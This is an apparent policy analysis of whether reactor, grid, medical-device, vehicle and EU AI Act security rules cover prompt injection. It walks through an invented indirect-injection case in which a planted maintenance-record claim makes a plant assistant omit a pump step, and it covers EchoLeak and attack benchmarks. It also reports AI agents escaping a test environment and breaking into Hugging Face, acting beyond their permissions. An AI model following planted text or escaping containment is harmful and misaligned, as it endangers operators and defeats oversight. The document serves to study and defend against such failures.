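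Direct evidence about computer security rules is scarcer. *What Work?* studied New York's cybersecurity rules for financial companies using a quasi-experiment, which estimates a rule's effect without randomly assigning companies to groups. It found that the rules meaningfully reduced data breaches, but that the effect might not carry over to other settings. Data breaches also differ from attacks that disable equipment such as pumps. On the grid standards, Clark-Ginsberg argues in *Regulating Complex Critical Infrastructure Risks* that imperfect regulations may still improve how companies manage risk. This modest claim concerns risk management, not the number of successful attacks.

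It is hard to test whether a rule works by counting attacks before and after it, because the counts are poor. British regulations require operators of essential services to report incidents that significantly disrupt those services. Ali (2026) obtained the 2024 figures for *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* and found 30 reports of cyber incidents. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of British intelligence, recorded 89 serious incidents in its 2024 reporting year. The two figures may not cover the same organisations or exactly the same months, so the difference does not show that operators hid 59 attacks.

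A duty to report disruption also misses espionage that disrupts nothing. All the reportable cyberattacks on healthcare in England were ransomware, whereas 36% of the attacks reported by CISA in the United States involved espionage. The intruders that the grid's new monitoring standard is meant to find would be missing from statistics based on such a duty until they caused damage.

The thresholds in existing rules offer a better test. Section 1433 covers American water systems with more than 3,300 customers. Researchers could compare how systems just above and just below that threshold fared in the attacks of 2026, since the two groups should be similar in most other ways. A clear difference would be the strongest evidence so far for or against a security rule in any of these sectors.

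### When regulators relax the rules

The lack of evidence matters most when companies ask for relief from a rule, because they can document its costs but the regulator can't show what the rule has prevented. Regulators have relaxed or withdrawn requirements in three of the eight cases, at very different speeds.

EPA withdrew its memorandum after seven months because of litigation. TSA rewrote its detailed pipeline directive after twelve months. According to Dempsey, the original had ordered companies to reset every password on their office systems by August 25, 2021, and on their control equipment by November 23, and to install software fixes within 30 days of release. The revision limited these duties to critical systems and let each company set its own schedule. It also dropped a requirement to run only approved programs and one to adopt "zero trust", the principle that a network should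 not automatically trust any device on it. But in some respects companies had more to do, because the revision replaced weekly virus scans with continuous monitoring and arguably strengthened the rules on keeping activity logs.

Nuclear plants waited much longer for relief. The NRC refused the industry's petition. In 2026, 17 years after the rule, a president's order to reduce regulatory burdens led to shorter inspections and a proposal for fewer security controls.

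Regulators do not always relax their rules over time. The grid standards have grown since 2008 to cover suppliers and intruders already inside a network. Congress made the FDA's main demands binding in 2022, and the agency's guidance grew from nine pages to 57 the year after. In both sectors, new attacks or newly discovered flaws kept giving officials reasons to ask for more. At nuclear plants, by contrast, the cyberattack reporting rule produced no notifications in ten years, and the NRC has proposed to abolish it.

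## Attacks through natural language, and whether existing rules reach them

An attacker can redirect a language model by getting an ordinary sentence into its input. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, so most of the rules described above predate it. Whether those rules cover such attacks depends on a few phrases that officials wrote with networks and malicious software in mind.

Suppose a nuclear plant gives its operators an assistant that uses a language model. An operator is about to restart a cooling pump after a repair and asks the assistant for the next step. The assistant retrieves the approved procedure and the pump's maintenance record and puts both into the model's input. The procedure tells the operator to open the inlet valve before starting the pump. But an attacker has falsely written in the maintenance record that a redesign made this step unnecessary. The assistant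 leaves the step out, and the operator damages the pump by starting it with the inlet valve closed.

The example is invented, but similar systems exist. Fu and Gabriel's *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (2026) describes one that helps operators at two gas power plants understand the plants' controls. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a language model that gave step-by-step advice on starting up a test rig for small reactors. Ontario Power Generation, which runs nuclear plants in Canada, supported the work on using AI to search equipment records described in *AI-Assisted Knowledge Access for Legacy Enterprise Asset Management in Energy Operations* (2026).

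### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. The developer's instructions, the operator's question, the procedure and the maintenance record all arrive in the same sequence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data in that sequence. Developers can label the maintenance record as data, but the label is just more text. Training the model to prioritize the developer's instructions makes an attack less likely to work but does not rule it out.

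In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides it in material the model will read later, as in the pump example. The indirect form is probably more dangerous in a plant, because the attacker doesn't need access to the assistant and the operator has no reason to suspect anything.

The planted sentence in the example makes a false claim but gives the assistant no instruction. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a claim is still prompt injection if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. A maintenance record is the proper source for the date of a repair, so a false date would be ordinary misinformation. It is not the proper source for the steps of a procedure, so by this test a false claim about those steps is prompt injection. The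 distinction is useful for regulators because a definition limited to hidden commands would miss the attack on the pump.

### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not work here

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A website might build a command that includes whatever a customer types into a search box. In SQL injection, the attacker types something that the database treats as part of the command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the customer's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

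David C expects no equivalent remedy, mainly because a language model has no separate place for commands. The available defences try to impose that separation. Filters for known phrases are especially weak, since an attacker can rephrase a request in endless ways. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an attacker may always be able to trick into misusing its authority.

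This forecast applies to current designs, and somebody may invent a model that separates the two. SQL injection remained common for years even though it had a dependable remedy. Researchers first described it in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, after programmers had built many websites without protection. David C fears that developers are repeating this pattern by adding language models to most applications.

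His advice is to limit the damage with ordinary software. For example, when a model reads text from an outsider, the system should reduce the model's permissions to those the outsider would have. That would help if the plant's assistant could operate valves, but in the example it can only give advice, and the operator has the permissions. A better safeguard there would be a conventional program that checks the assistant's answer against the approved procedure and blocks any answer that omits a step. Fu and Gabriel's system partly follows this approach. Fixed software retrieves the evidence, and the model only interprets some of the questions and explains what the software finds.

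### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's documents and messages. Instructions hidden in material Copilot processed could make it disclose private data without the user clicking anything. The security firm Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had rolled out a fix by June, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025). Willison had already seen the same pattern in a dozen products.

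According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack and customers did not need to do anything. Unlike the makers of pacemakers and cars, the maker of a cloud service can repair it for every customer at once. But Microsoft closed only one route to the data, and the underlying model still had no boundary between instructions and data.

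The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's copy of that entry, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and classes it as command injection, a category that predates language models.

### How well defences hold

The best models have become much harder to redirect. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against the most resistant model and 8.5% of the time against the least resistant. Participants could read the preceding conversation before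 writing their attacks, which outsiders usually cannot do.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports results from September on a benchmark that the competition's organiser built from attacks of this kind. Single attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. The same number of attempts succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best model from any other developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. Anthropic warns that a model can do well against a fixed set of known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

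A failure rate of 0.1% would be good for a mechanical part, but an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, 500 of them would give a 39% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999^500). Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one wording may resist similar ones, but attackers also learn from their failures. VentureBeat reported that when an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was controlling a computer through its screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, 200 attempts produced no successes.

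Results across a wider range of models are worse. *INFUSE* (2026) found that attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average. In *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026), a program that screened incoming text for attacks cut the success rate of one attack method against one model from 55% to 12%.

Zhang and colleagues tested something closer to the pump example. In one of their 90 cases, an assistant had to settle a customer's refund using the platform's record, which listed an authorised amount of $899.99, but the amount in the customer's evidence was $1,074.99. Across five models, such attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time without a defence. They still succeeded 15.4% of the time when a policy restricted which tools the assistant could use and how, because the attacker only needed it to use a permitted tool with the wrong value. With another defence, which tried to find and remove planted text, explicit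 attempts to change the assistant's goal succeeded 2.4% of the time, but false claims about the current state of affairs still succeeded 12.1% of the time. The planted claim about the pump's redesign is of this second kind, so it would also be hard to catch.

In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) asked five models to turn industrial documents, such as safety data sheets and technicians' maintenance notes, into standard forms. For each attack, they planted text either in the document or at the end of the request. Of 3,000 attacks, 65.1% succeeded. Attempts to insert false information worked best, succeeding 97% of the time in the maintenance task.

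That figure probably overstates the danger to a well-equipped plant, since three of the five models were small ones that anyone can download. Across all types of attack, the success rate was more than 80% against those three and 10.7% against a Claude Sonnet model, although 45% of attempts to insert false information worked on Claude. Power plants may also have reason to choose small models since, as Fu and Gabriel note, site policies restrict data from leaving the plant and on-site computing power is limited. Isolation protects a plant from network intruders but could therefore leave it with a model that is easier to redirect.

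Checks outside the model have done better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every defence that relied on the model eventually failed under sustained attack, while a filter on the output prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. The attackers were trying to extract secret information, which a filter can recognise. To detect a missing step in a procedure, a filter would need the correct procedure to compare with the answer.

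### Robots and vehicles

Planted text can also be a sign or note in front of a camera. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) placed printed notes on a robot's worktable, photographed the scene, and asked three models to plan how the robot should sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. Over 5,670 trials, the notes redirected GPT-4o 27.0% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 29.4% and Qwen3-VL-32B 5.0%. Stating the sorting rule in full did not protect the models. With Gemini, the attacks succeeded 41% of the time when the command included the rule and 21% when it named only the right basket.

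The robot never moved, so the trials measured bad plans rather than accidents. Masking all text in the photographs stopped every attack, but it would also prevent the robot from reading labels. The plant's assistant has the same problem because it needs to read maintenance records to do its job.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested misleading signs on models for emergency drone landing, driving and aerial object tracking, and on a real robotic vehicle. An attacker using such signs does not need access to the vehicle's software or network.

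### The wording of four rules

The table lists the parts of four binding rules that matter for the pump example. The last is from the EU AI Act, a 2024 law whose security requirements are in the European Commission's *Article 15*.

| Rule | What it covers | What counts as an attack | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 73.54 | Digital systems "associated with" safety, security and emergency functions, and their support systems | No definition, but a list of harms | Apply security controls in several layers |
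| UN Regulation 155 | Vehicles with at least one electronic control unit | Listed threats and "any other relevant risk" | Use the listed protections or "another appropriate mitigation" |
| Section 524B | Medical devices with software that can connect to the internet | No particular methods | Give "reasonable assurance" of security and supply software fixes |
| Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | Attempts by "unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" | Take measures appropriate to the circumstances and risks |

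### The nuclear rule

Under 73.54, a plant must decide whether the assistant is associated with a safety function or supports one. The plant could argue that a wrong answer from the assistant cannot harm safety by itself, because the approved procedure governs the pump and trained operators follow that procedure.

The argument that the rule covers the assistant is stronger if operators use it for steps on safety equipment. The assistant would then affect the pump through the operator, much as a technician's calibration tool can affect a protection system through its sensors. The NRC insisted in 2021 on covering such indirect effects. If office staff used the same software only to look up old purchase orders, the rule probably wouldn't cover it.

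The planted sentence could harm the integrity of data and the operation of equipment, both of which are on the NRC's list of harms. The case is harder to classify if the sentence comes from a contractor who has permission to write in the maintenance record, because the contractor has not bypassed any access controls. A plant might argue that the entry is not a cyberattack, just as a false entry in a paper logbook would not be. But an experienced operator might have questioned the logbook entry, whereas the assistant turned the planted sentence into a procedure step without showing its source.

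Passwords and isolated networks would keep most outsiders away from the record, but they would not stop the contractor or a false claim in a supplier's document. If the rule does not cover the maintenance database, an attacker could also insert text there for a protected system to read. However, the rule requires the plant's programme to ensure that attacks do not harm the functions of protected equipment. If inserted text counts as an attack, a plant that had applied every control in the catalogue could still fail to comply.

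*Prompt Injection and Adversarial Inputs*, a page on a personal website about AI in nuclear plants, gives a narrower reading of the NRC's rules. It lists such attacks as a gap because nobody wrote 73.54 or NEI 08-09 for attacks through natural language. That history is correct, but general wording can cover things its drafters did not foresee. The page also recommends checking where each document came from, which would confirm that the contractor wrote the entry but not that the entry was true.

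### The vehicle regulation

UN Regulation 155 applies to vehicles rather than nuclear plants, but a vehicle could include a similar assistant. Suppose a lorry's assistant reads a sentence that an attacker planted in the service record and, as a result, tells the driver to ignore a brake warning. The regulation clearly covers the lorry. Even if the model runs on the manufacturer's servers, the manufacturer must consider how the vehicle interacts with outside systems.

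The UNECE regulation defines a "threat" as any potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, an organisation or a person. This broad definition weakens one argument for excluding planted text from the regulation. The argument is that the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a sentence does not threaten a component. One of the listed threats, "accepting information from an unreliable or untrusted source", describes planted text almost exactly, though the list places it under communication channels.

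The matching protection is less helpful. The vehicle must verify that messages are authentic and unaltered, but a genuine record from the lorry's usual garage would pass, and a roadside sign has no sender to verify. The manufacturer would therefore need another protection. A good candidate is comparing information from different sources, which the annex suggests for falsified driving data. The lorry could check the service record against its own brake sensors. Watson and colleagues recommend the same approach for industrial documents.

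Manufacturers must also keep their risk assessments up to date. As researchers publish more tests like those of Burbano and colleagues, a company that puts a language model in a vehicle will find it harder to call these attacks irrelevant.

### The medical device law

Section 524B would cover an assistant that a manufacturer built into a network-connected infusion pump, but not a general-purpose assistant that a nurse consulted about the same pump, unless that assistant was itself a medical device. The risk to the patient could be identical, since in both cases a planted sentence might lead the nurse to skip a step.

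The law easily covers planted text aimed at the built-in assistant, because it applies however an attacker gets in. Its remedies fit less well, because a manufacturer must supply fixes for unacceptable weaknesses but cannot send out an update that gives the model a dependable boundary between instructions and data. The manufacturer could add checks outside the model, limit what the assistant reads or remove the feature. The software bill of materials might name the model, but it would not show whether the model resists planted text. Much would depend on whether an FDA reviewer asked for evidence of "reasonable assurance" against this kind of attack before the device went on sale.

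### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Of the four rules, only Article 15 specifically addresses attacks on AI models. It does not mention prompt injection, but it covers attempts to alter a system's outputs, and a planted sentence is plainly such an attempt. The article also requires measures, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that the article's list of attacks is not exhaustive. They would also include jailbreaks, in which users get around a model's restrictions.

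They propose testing whether a weakness is specific to AI by asking whether it would disappear if a conventional program replaced the model. In the pump example it would, because a conventional search tool would show the operator the maintenance record and the procedure separately, with the valve step still in the procedure.

The contractor is again a difficult case, because the article refers to "unauthorised third parties" and he is authorised to write in the record. Under Zhang and colleagues' distinction, he might still count as unauthorised, because he has authority over the record but not over the procedure. However, a court might not read the phrase that way.

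The larger obstacle is scope, because Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity, and the Act defines safety components to include those whose malfunction endangers people or property. If the plant were in France, its lawyers could argue that the assistant only informs an operator, who makes the decision. A regulator could reply that the operator asked the assistant because he did not intend to look up the step himself.

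Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, but only "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues read this as a slightly lower standard, which they think reflects how little control a company has over attackers. The Act also allows some risk to remain if it is acceptable. This is realistic, since no company can promise complete resistance, but Article 15 does not say what rate of successful attacks would be acceptable for an assistant in a nuclear plant.

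### Two readings

People who think the existing rules already cover these attacks can point to the rules' wording. Three of the four rules describe harms or results, whatever the method, and the fourth, Regulation 155, adds a general duty to its list. Supporters of this view can also point out that NHTSA treated the Jeep's open port as a safety defect although no rule mentioned software security. The catalogue entry for EchoLeak put prompt injection in an existing category of software flaw, which makes it harder to argue that prompt injection is not a cyberattack.

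The opposing view is that the rules, including their scope tests and lists of controls, are based on the assumption that an intruder gets into a system. *AI Insights*, a British government guidance document, describes attacks through prompts as "fundamentally different from traditional cybersecurity risks". A regulator that suddenly applied old wording to these attacks might also be accused of making a new rule without public comment, the complaint that defeated EPA's memorandum. The NRC would be in a better position than EPA was, because 73.54 is already about cyberattacks.

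The broad reading is more convincing on whether planted text is an attack. The narrow reading is stronger on scope and controls, because an assistant that only gives advice can fall outside all four rules, and most of the controls they list protect access to a system, not the truth of what it reads. Even where these rules don't apply, a company might be liable for harm, but *Prompt Injection* (Millendorf, 2026) finds it unclear whether failing to test for such attacks would count as negligence, fall under product liability or need a new law.

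The broad reading would also be demanding in practice. Section 73.54 requires "high assurance" of protection, and no defence inside a language model currently provides it. A plant that accepted this reading would have to put an independent check on every safety-related answer or keep the assistant away from such work. Without referring to any regulation, David C similarly concludes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model.

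## What regulators have done about these attacks since 2022

Security agencies have warned about prompt injection since 2023, and the European Union has passed a law whose wording probably covers it. But no regulator of reactors, power grids, medical devices or vehicles appears to have issued a binding rule that names it, and no public enforcement case is about it.

| Date | Prompt injection | Time since demonstration |
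|---|---|---|
| Public demonstration | September 2022 | |
| First official guidance | November 2023 (agencies from 18 countries) | 1 year 2 months |
| First binding rule | June 2024 (EU AI Act, high-risk systems only) | 1 year 9 months |
| Full compliance due | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | 5 years 3 months or 5 years 11 months |
| First enforcement | None | – |

This looks much faster than the roughly 14 years that nuclear plants, European carmakers and medical device makers had between demonstration and full compliance. However, the European Commission had put a clause about inputs designed to mislead an AI model into its first draft of the Act in April 2021, before anyone had demonstrated prompt injection. The grid standards were likewise already being written when the Aurora test took place. The third and fourth rows would be empty for an American reactor, grid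 operator or carmaker.

### Advice from security agencies

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned developers about prompt injection in August 2023. That November it joined the American agency CISA and others in publishing guidelines for secure AI development, which mention the attack. In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary code of practice on AI security, which lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. ETSI, a European standards body, later based a standard on the code.

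In the United States, most of the work has come from NIST, which defined direct and indirect prompt injection in its January 2024 catalogue of attacks on machine learning. A year later, its AI Safety Institute published a test of how easily planted text could hijack an AI agent, a system that uses a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as e-mail. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time, while new attacks that the testers developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. The best models now resist such attacks much better, but a manufacturer's score against last year's attacks could still badly mislead a regulator.

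In January 2026 NIST asked the public how to secure AI agents, and in February it began an initiative on standards for them. NIST cannot compel anyone to follow its advice, but other agencies can. TSA drew on NIST's guidelines for its second pipeline directive, so a NIST document about agents could also become the basis of a rule.

The advice closest to the pump example came in December 2025, when CISA, its Australian counterpart and several other agencies published principles for using AI in industrial control systems. They advised that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these systems. The operator in the example made the decision himself, but he relied on a procedure that the assistant had altered, so a plant could follow this advice and still damage the pump.

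Agencies then turned their attention to AI agents. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) listed an international warning about them in its May digest. In July the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security noted in *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure, and said they can automate "repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks". Some repetitive, well-defined tasks may not be low-risk, such as restarting a pump in a nuclear plant after a repair.

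### The NRC's search for gaps

The NRC has studied AI for longer than most safety regulators but has not yet produced guidance on attacks through language. In September 2024 it published a paper with the British and Canadian nuclear regulators on principles for AI in nuclear applications. A month later it published an assessment, begun in June 2023, of its own rules. The NRC reports that the assessment covered its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and found them generally sufficient to accommodate AI.

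That finding is about whether the rules were flexible and adequate enough to support the use of AI. It doesn't resolve the question raised by the pump example, because a rule can allow a plant to use an assistant without requiring the plant to protect the assistant from planted text.

The contractor, the Southwest Research Institute, found possible gaps in 71 guides, about one in seven. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025), a set of slides from an NRC data scientist, sorts them into eight categories, including guides that assume a person carries out an action, start-up test programmes that may leave out AI, and software for critical applications. None of the eight is about attacks. The institute recommended new guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design and checking an AI system's calculations and predictions. Fail-safe design might help against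 planted text, because a system that falls back on the approved procedure whenever its sources conflict would have kept the valve step.

An NRC working group considered nine ways to respond and presented its conclusions in September 2025.

| Preferred | Less desirable |
|---|---|
| Technical report | Revise existing guides one by one |
| Research letter | Rely on standards written by professional bodies |
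| Interim guidance for staff | Change nothing |
| Desk guide for staff | Start a new rulemaking |
| One regulatory guide for all uses of AI | |

The group held this preference because it knew of few uses of AI in the nuclear industry, and those were immature. It was almost as reluctant to take no action as to write a rule. Dennis explains that without guidance, applicants and NRC reviewers struggle to tell whether an application is complete. He also asked the industry whether it would prefer guidance from the NRC or would rather lead the work itself, as it had with NEI 04-04.

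The group recommended letting each part of the agency choose the kind of document that suits it. In its example, which is about computer security, a desk guide might help inspectors but would not help a plant write its cybersecurity plan. This approach is sensible, but it means nobody has to deal with planted text until the cybersecurity staff choose to.

In May 2026, the NRC sought a contractor to list how plants use AI or plan to, identify the security risks each use creates, and compare those risks with RG 5.71 to find gaps, according to Washington Technology's *NRC seeks research foundation for AI regulation in nuclear plants*. The contractor would also draft a method for assessing AI systems and write a report to guide future regulations and guidance. In the solicitation, the NRC wrote that AI would "potentially require new cybersecurity regulatory guidance". It capped the contract at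 $250,000, which would pay for perhaps one or two specialists for a year.

The solicitation came 19 months after the assessment and a month before the NRC proposed removing about 19% of the controls in the same guide. Finding the gaps first would have been more logical. The cuts may do little to weaken defenses against planted text, because few of the controls would have stopped it.

The NRC also has its own reason to understand these attacks. It is working with the French and German authorities on a method for using language processing in nuclear oversight. Its part of the project is to classify the narratives in event reports. Plant operators write those reports, so if the NRC uses a language model to read them, the model's input will come from the companies the NRC inspects. The agency intends to keep expert judgement "firmly in the loop", but that will help only if the experts read the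 original reports.

### The FDA's questions

The FDA has come closer to asking manufacturers about planted text. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on medical devices that use AI. It has also recognised CR515, a report by the medical technology association AAMI on the security of such devices. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes both.

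The law firm Hogan Lovells lists seven AI-specific risks from the FDA draft: data poisoning (corrupting the examples a model learns from), model theft, model evasion, data leakage, the exploitation of overfitting (a model's excessive reliance on its training examples), the manipulation of bias, and performance drift. Prompt injection is not among them. The AAMI report has 15 types of threat. Hogan Lovells describes five of these, and none is called prompt injection.

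The nearest match is evasion, in which an attacker crafts an input to make the model give a wrong answer. A manufacturer could reasonably classify planted text as evasion, but the firm describes evasion in the AAMI report as causing misclassification. That description fits software that sorts scans into normal and suspicious better than an assistant that leaves out a step. Many of the recommended defences also belong to the earlier kind of AI. For example, checking that nobody has altered the training data does not protect against text planted after training. Verifying inputs and monitoring for anomalies are more relevant, though a false maintenance entry may look ordinary.

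FDA reviewers are acting before the guidance is final. The law firm Hogan Lovells has noticed a "dramatic increase" in the agency's security questions about AI devices, including questions about data poisoning and access to personal data. Some companies were surprised to get detailed questions about products that never go online and have only a USB port. The firm gives no figures and sees only its own clients, but its account fits how reviewers used the 2014 guidance. Reviewers could already ask for evidence about planted text under section 524B, but the draft gives them little help in judging the answer.

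### Grid and vehicle regulators

The grid and vehicle regulators have done less. FERC's auditors have raised the issue of AI tools' access to protected information, but their concern is where a utility's data goes rather than attacks that use text to manipulate the tool. No approved CIP standard appears to mention language models. The proposed 100-series standards for cloud systems could suit an assistant that runs on a provider's servers better than the current standards do.

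NHTSA's current best practices date from 2022. Neither NHTSA nor the UN forum in Geneva seems to have published anything about planted instructions. In Europe, the general duty in Regulation 155 still applies. The AI Act will add little to it, because the Act leaves vehicles and aircraft mainly to their own approval laws.

### Binding law in the European Union

Three EU laws could apply to planted text, and most of their duties have yet to take effect.

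| Law | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Products with software that can connect to other devices or networks | September 11, 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | New machines, including industrial robots | January 20, 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Stand-alone systems, such as safety components in electricity supply | December 2, 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, remaining duties | Same products as above | December 11, 2027 |
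| AI Act, high-risk duties | AI in products under other EU safety laws, such as lifts | August 2, 2028 |

The AI Act's high-risk duties, including the security requirements in Article 15, were due to apply from August 2026. The EU postponed them that year, partly because the technical standards were late. In 2023 the Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply. Without one, the company and the authority checking it would each have to work out what "resilient" means for a system that no one can make fully resistant to attack.

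The Machinery Regulation requires a machine's control system to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that lead to a hazardous situation. It does not mention prompt injection, but the printed notes that misled the sorting robot's planner in Samarakoon and colleagues' experiments fit this description. Researchers have now published enough such tests to make this kind of attack foreseeable. A factory robot that follows written instructions picked up by its camera may therefore come under a binding security rule earlier than the assistant in a power station.

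The Cyber Resilience Act has the most demanding wording. Since September, manufacturers have had to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. From December 2027, they must also ensure that the products they put on the market have no known exploitable vulnerabilities. Flack (2026), in *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze*, treats the September deadline as one of several overlapping British and European duties that companies' security chiefs now have to manage.

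That requirement is awkward for anyone selling a language model assistant, because these assistants are known to be susceptible to planted text, and nobody can remove that susceptibility. A company selling pump-monitoring software with a built-in assistant, for example, could not lawfully sell it if the authorities treated the susceptibility itself as a vulnerability. They are more likely to look at particular flaws, such as a route by which planted text can reach a valve command, and the Act ties its requirements to the manufacturer's assessment of the risks. But there is no official answer yet. The Act does not cover cars, certified aircraft equipment or medical devices, which have their own rules.

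### The Hugging Face break-in

The event that has done most to make officials act on AI security since 2022 was a break-in by AI models, not a prompt injection. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped an isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

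The agents pursued their task by means that OpenAI had not permitted, though no outsider had planted text to redirect them. A duty to screen what a model reads would therefore not have helped. Some protections work against both problems. An agent that cannot reach the internet or hold powerful passwords can do less damage, whether an attacker's text or its own reasoning misdirects it.

Britain's minister for AI responded to this wider danger on October 12 in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). He did not name Hugging Face but warned of serious incidents in which agents "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions". He announced that the government was planning how to respond when agents cause serious harm. The work involves the NCSC and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models.

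He also said the government was considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including a way to identify and report near misses. The bill, then in the House of Lords, covers essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. The NRC is moving in the other direction with its cyberattack reporting rule. The British idea makes more sense for AI, since officials know very little about how often agents go wrong in essential services.

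A week later, on October 19, the government tabled an amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it would help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Companies would not know their exact duties until after secondary legislation and a consultation with industry.

Duties to report incidents should cover agents that have been attacked as well as agents that misbehave on their own. When an agent at a water company opens the wrong valve, its operators will not know at first whether it misunderstood its task or followed an instruction planted by an attacker. A duty to report the event whatever its cause would cover prompt injection even if the rule did not define that term.

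Four British regulators, responsible for competition, finance, data protection and communications, have been working on personal AI agents through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Such agents can act for people in everyday matters such as shopping or banking. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), published on October 30, sets out how existing law applies to these agents. On November 16 the regulators wrote to ministers about their joint work and what they expect of firms (DRCF, 2026). The letter is addressed to the government, so it creates no new duty for any company.

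A week later, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out the financial regulator's own expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Under its existing rules, the FCA can fine the firms it authorises, so its expectations carry more weight than the joint letter. Its powers do not cover control systems in plants.

Canada's AI safety institute has addressed containment, which Hugging Face showed to be difficult. *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines* (Kervin, 2026) reported on December 4 that the new federal recommendations explain how to restrict an agent's access and limit the damage if something goes wrong. University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment* describes a playbook that organisations can adapt to their own level of risk. The approach resembles David C's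 advice to assume that prompt injection will sometimes succeed. But the guidance is voluntary, and each organisation decides how much risk it faces, as American utilities once decided which of their assets were critical.

### Lawsuits and investigations

California has made the most forceful use of existing law. On November 16 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state relies on two old, general laws: its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

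Much of the complaint is about honesty. Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public. He wants the court to order the company to change how it works, pay penalties and surrender profits. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes a company spokesman who replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

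The penalties alone may not worry a company of that size. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000. Counting every customer whom OpenAI misled would give a far larger figure. The court orders probably matter more, since a judge could make one company adopt safeguards that no regulation yet requires of the industry.

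Other states have put pressure on OpenAI too. Pennsylvania's Attorney General Sunday joined a coalition that demanded more transparency about the break-in.

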